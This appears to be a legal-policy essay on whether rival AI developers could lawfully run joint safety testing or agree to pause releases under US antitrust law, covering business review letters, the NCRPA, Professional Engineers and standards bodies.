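The testers would also learn what the model can do, because testing whether it can break into a network shows how well it writes code. If Alder's next model was disappointing, its rivals could compete less hard. The three companies might also drift into separate specialities once each had seen where the others were strongest, and Felstead warns that even an unspoken division of the market may look suspect.

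Smaller rivals could also suffer. If banks and government departments began to require models that had passed the three companies' tests, a start-up that could not join the agreement would lose sales however safe its model was.

The companies could deal with most of these problems by changing the plan before they applied. An independent laboratory could hold the models and run tests written by engineers from all three companies. Each developer would receive the full results for its own model, while the others would learn only the type of danger, the test that revealed it and any remedy. To conceal release dates, each company could submit its most advanced model on a fixed day every quarter, whether or not it planned to release that model. Any developer could join on published terms, with fees that rose with its revenue. Each company would make its own release decisions without discussing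 them with the others.

These safeguards would make the testing less effective. Good testers adjust their attacks as the model responds, so a fixed set of tests would miss some of the problems they would find. The companies could send a few engineers to work at the laboratory and keep them away from product planning for several months afterwards. With only three companies taking part, they might still guess whose model had failed, so the laboratory should wait to report a failure until the developer has fixed it, unless the danger is urgent.

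If the companies submitted the revised plan, the Division would most likely issue a letter stating that it has no present intention to challenge it. It would list the safeguards, above all the separate release decisions, as facts on which its answer depended. It might add that shared testing could give customers better models at a lower cost. But the Division could also decline to take a view, because the market is concentrated and no past letter deals with anything very similar. It would be more likely to decline if the companies submitted the original plan, in which rivals handled one another's models directly.

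The companies could get some protection from private plaintiffs under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 (NCRPA). Felstead explains that courts must apply the rule of reason to a contract for a qualifying research venture, under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC of the venture, they can limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses instead of three times that amount. They may also recover their legal fees if they win. Felstead thinks designing and running safety tests together would probably qualify, so the three companies would do well to file a notification as well as ask for a letter.

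### The same plan with a promise to delay

Now suppose the contract also provides that if any of the three companies' models fails a test, all three must hold back their next releases until the laboratory is satisfied that the danger is under control.

If Alder's model fails under the first plan, Alder receives a report and decides what to do, and Birch can still release its own model, which passed. Under the new clause, Birch must withhold its finished model from customers because Alder's failed. The safeguards help little because they limit what the companies learn about one another, and the harm now comes from their promise to hold back products. Such an agreement between rivals is an output restriction, which courts usually condemn per se.

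The companies' best argument would be that the testing depends on the clause. Courts have long accepted some restraints that support a legitimate deal. The U.S. Supreme Court traces the idea to *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, an English case of 1711 about a man who sold a bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise was lawful because it covered a limited time and area and made it easier to sell a business. Alder, Birch and Cedar could argue that nobody will submit a model to a strict test if failing it lets two rivals get ahead, and that the clause prevents this.

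This argument has some merit, but the Division could reasonably answer that a developer that falls behind because its model is dangerous has a strong reason to build a safer one, and that the clause would remove that reason. The companies could also encourage honest testing in less drastic ways, such as keeping failures confidential while a developer repairs its model.

The clause would also deny the companies the benefits of the NCRPA, because the act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict how the participants market or distribute their products. Making the clause vaguer would not solve the problem. A pause works only if developers commit to it, report failures and can check on one another, and Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the same features help to prove an illegal agreement.

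The Division would probably raise its concerns during the review, and the companies would then drop the clause or withdraw their request. If they insisted on an answer, the Division might accept the testing and say that it would challenge the delay. The companies would be safer if each separately published a policy on what it would do after a failed test, without promising the others that it would follow it.

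### *Professional Engineers* and the safety defence

The three companies would want to tell the Division that a delay could prevent a catastrophe. Their main obstacle would be *Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument.

The engineers' society had a code of ethics that forbade its 69,000 members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The government sued in 1972, and the trial judge rejected the society's safety defence without deciding whether price competition endangered the public. The U.S. Supreme Court took the case to settle whether the judge should have examined the evidence.

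The Court held that the judge did not need to. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether competition is good for the public, because Congress has already decided that it is. The Court called the society's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An industry that believes competition does not suit it has to ask Congress for an exemption.

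A court might therefore never weigh the three developers' evidence of danger, however good. They justify a joint delay by saying that competing to release models first makes the models less safe, much as the society said that competing on price made buildings less safe.

The original testing plan could still be lawful under this decision. The Court accepted that a client might reasonably care more about safety than price, and that an engineer acting alone might refuse to quote a fee before understanding the job. The society's mistake was to impose its own view of competition on the whole market. By the same reasoning, a developer can hold back its own model, and a customer can insist on one that has passed a test.

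The Court also said that ethical rules can promote competition, and it left the society free to seek approval for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. AI developers might similarly agree never to advertise that a model passed a test it failed. Such a rule would restrict false claims without restricting the models themselves.

Felstead suggests that a court might treat AI differently because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The second reason does little to distinguish AI, since a badly designed bridge also mostly endangers people who did not hire the engineer. The scale of the risks is a better distinction. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity*, allows that "a sufficiently powerful threat" might overwhelm the courts' usual resistance to agreements that restrain innovation.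 But the Division would take a large risk by basing a letter on the hope that a court would treat AI differently.

An expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel in November 2026 objected to the agencies even trying to weigh safety against competition. The expert thought this was beyond their remit and expertise, and that it would allow many other social and economic goals into the analysis. Developers would therefore do better to use their safety evidence to show that testing improves the product and that each part of the plan is necessary.

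### The case for asking

Felstead calls a business review a "more onerous" route than new guidelines and would rather Congress acted. Felstead's proposals include amending the NCRPA to cover output restrictions that have a demonstrable link to reducing a risk, if companies agree on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. They also include exempting the sharing of information about AI risks, as Congress did for cyber threats in 2015. In May 2025, the Law Reform Institute drafted such an exemption, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, which would also cover "assistance" with those risks. Felstead reports that the institute's proposal would let the agencies seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct.

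All of these need action by Congress or the agencies. A business review is the only one of Felstead's main proposals that developers can start themselves. Felstead also suggested that the Department invite AI laboratories to apply. The Division's general invitation to businesses in July 2026 partly followed this suggestion.

Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, likewise thinks developers can use existing options, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Developers can combine some of them. For example, Alder, Birch and Cedar could use a letter to reduce the risk of a federal case and an NCRPA notification to reduce the damages private plaintiffs could win.

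The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. The most common response was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance. One expert feared Congress would write a single rule that fitted few situations well. Another thought a standards-setting organisation might be able to deal with safety under existing law. Only one quoted expert seemed open to an exemption, and that expert would also have accepted guidance.

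The panel is useful evidence of what antitrust specialists think, but it is not a survey. The Chamber, which lobbies for businesses, quoted its experts anonymously and did not say how many held each view. The experts who favoured business review letters were not arguing that the Division should clear a slowdown.

A letter would protect only Alder, Birch and Cedar, but every other developer's lawyers could read its reasoning. This helps explain why nobody wants to go first. The first applicants would bear the expense and scrutiny, while their competitors would get much of the benefit without either. The Frontier Model Forum could spread the burden by preparing a request on behalf of its members.

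### Objections and replies

Lawyers are likely to worry most about disclosure to the Division and the public. Disclosure is tolerable for mutual testing, because the companies would be disclosing that they test for dangers and decide separately about releases, which is close to what a defendant in *Buist* would want to prove. A company whose files contain talk of a joint slowdown takes a much greater risk, because its request could start an investigation it might otherwise have avoided.

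An answer could also arrive after the models it was meant to cover have been released. Alder, Birch and Cedar have partly solved this by asking about a permanent arrangement, so they would miss only the first two rounds of testing if the answer took six months. In the meantime, they could test one another's released models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 without a letter. A developer that suspects a serious danger in next month's model should not wait for the Division. It can hire an outside tester without an agreement with a rival.

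Felstead suggests that developers may not have applied because they fear the Division would decline to state its intentions. They could reduce that risk by asking about one narrow plan and withdrawing if the review went badly. It is also much cheaper to learn of an objection before building a laboratory than after. But a published refusal might lead other developers' lawyers to advise against testing that they would previously have approved.

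Political influence is harder to deal with. The Trump administration has dismissed the companies' bid for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts thought a business review letter suitable but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better". Companies would still be exposed to politics if they didn't request a letter, since the Division can investigate them anyway. Another Chamber expert thought that guidance was arguably less exposed to politics than an act of Congress. The companies' best protection would be a plan modest enough that the next administration, of either party, would have little reason to revoke the letter.

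The Division's lawyers also have no special knowledge of AI, and would struggle to say whether a test for biological weapons skills works. But they would need to decide only whether the testing restricts competition, just as they cleared the hair braiders' safety advice without judging whether it was adequate. If a technical question did affect competition, they could work with cybersecurity and technical agencies, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute has suggested the antitrust agencies do on safe harbours for AI.

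Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they propose a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". A company that applies for a letter can fairly reply that it is not asking for an exemption. Still, companies could also use a letter to hide improper talks. Three developers might obtain one for a harmless testing plan and then discuss release dates after the meetings. An independent lawyer who attended the meetings and kept a record would make that harder.

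One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts would rather regulate AI in advance, because the major developers have shown that they lack the incentive to make it safe by themselves. A letter cannot force a reluctant developer to join a testing scheme, but it would not hinder regulation, and regulators could use the tests that the companies had developed.

### Hovenkamp's alternative: a standards body

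Hovenkamp also distrusts a direct agreement among developers to restrain innovation. Competitors want to maximise profits, so if they chose together how much to innovate, they would almost certainly choose much less than is best for the public. Hovenkamp thinks legislation would not be ideal either, because many interest groups influence it and it cannot keep up with rapid change. Hovenkamp would prefer a properly designed standards organisation, perhaps with government members.

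The United States has about 600 private standards organisations. Courts now judge genuine private safety standards under the rule of reason and usually approve them, although the Supreme Court was very suspicious of such standards in the 1960s. Hovenkamp's leading example is *Eliason*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the National Sanitation Foundation's standards for commercial refrigerators. Manufacturers could read the requirements before they sold anything, and states could use them in their own safety rules. A manufacturer whose design the foundation had rejected could win only by showing discrimination, or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable" as a whole.

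Hovenkamp adds that members of a standards body may agree not to deploy or use a product that the body has identified as unsafe. If Alder, Birch and Cedar belonged to a body with such a rule, Alder would have to hold back the model that failed, but Birch could still sell the one that passed. The public would be protected from the model known to be dangerous, and the companies would still compete with all their other models. The main loss would be the general pause, which could matter if Alder's failure suggested that the test had missed the same danger in Birch's model.

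Companies can also use a standards body to exclude competitors. Hovenkamp describes *Allied Tube*, a case in which makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, had their allies in a standards body vote against plastic conduit regardless of its merits. Frontier developers could similarly vote for a test that no open-weights model could pass. Customers, independent researchers and smaller developers would therefore need enough votes to block such a test. The International Center for Law & Economics has asked the US agencies to confirm that they will treat cooperation on safety standards favourably under the rule of reason, but only if it remains open and nondiscriminatory.

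Standards would be harder to set for AI than for refrigerators. Engineers know fairly well what makes a refrigerator unsanitary, whereas AI researchers still disagree about what some safety tests show. A standards body that settled on a test too early could keep useful models off the market or approve dangerous ones. Any such body would also have to revise its standards for each new generation of models, probably faster than most are used to.

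Developers who prefer a standards body could still ask for a letter, as two engineering associations did in 2006 and 2007. As Felstead notes, the NCRPA also gives standards bodies themselves rule-of-reason treatment while they develop standards. It might be most useful to ask the Division whether members of an AI standards body could agree not to release models that fail its tests. That agreement would restrict output, but much less than a clause that also held back every model that passed.
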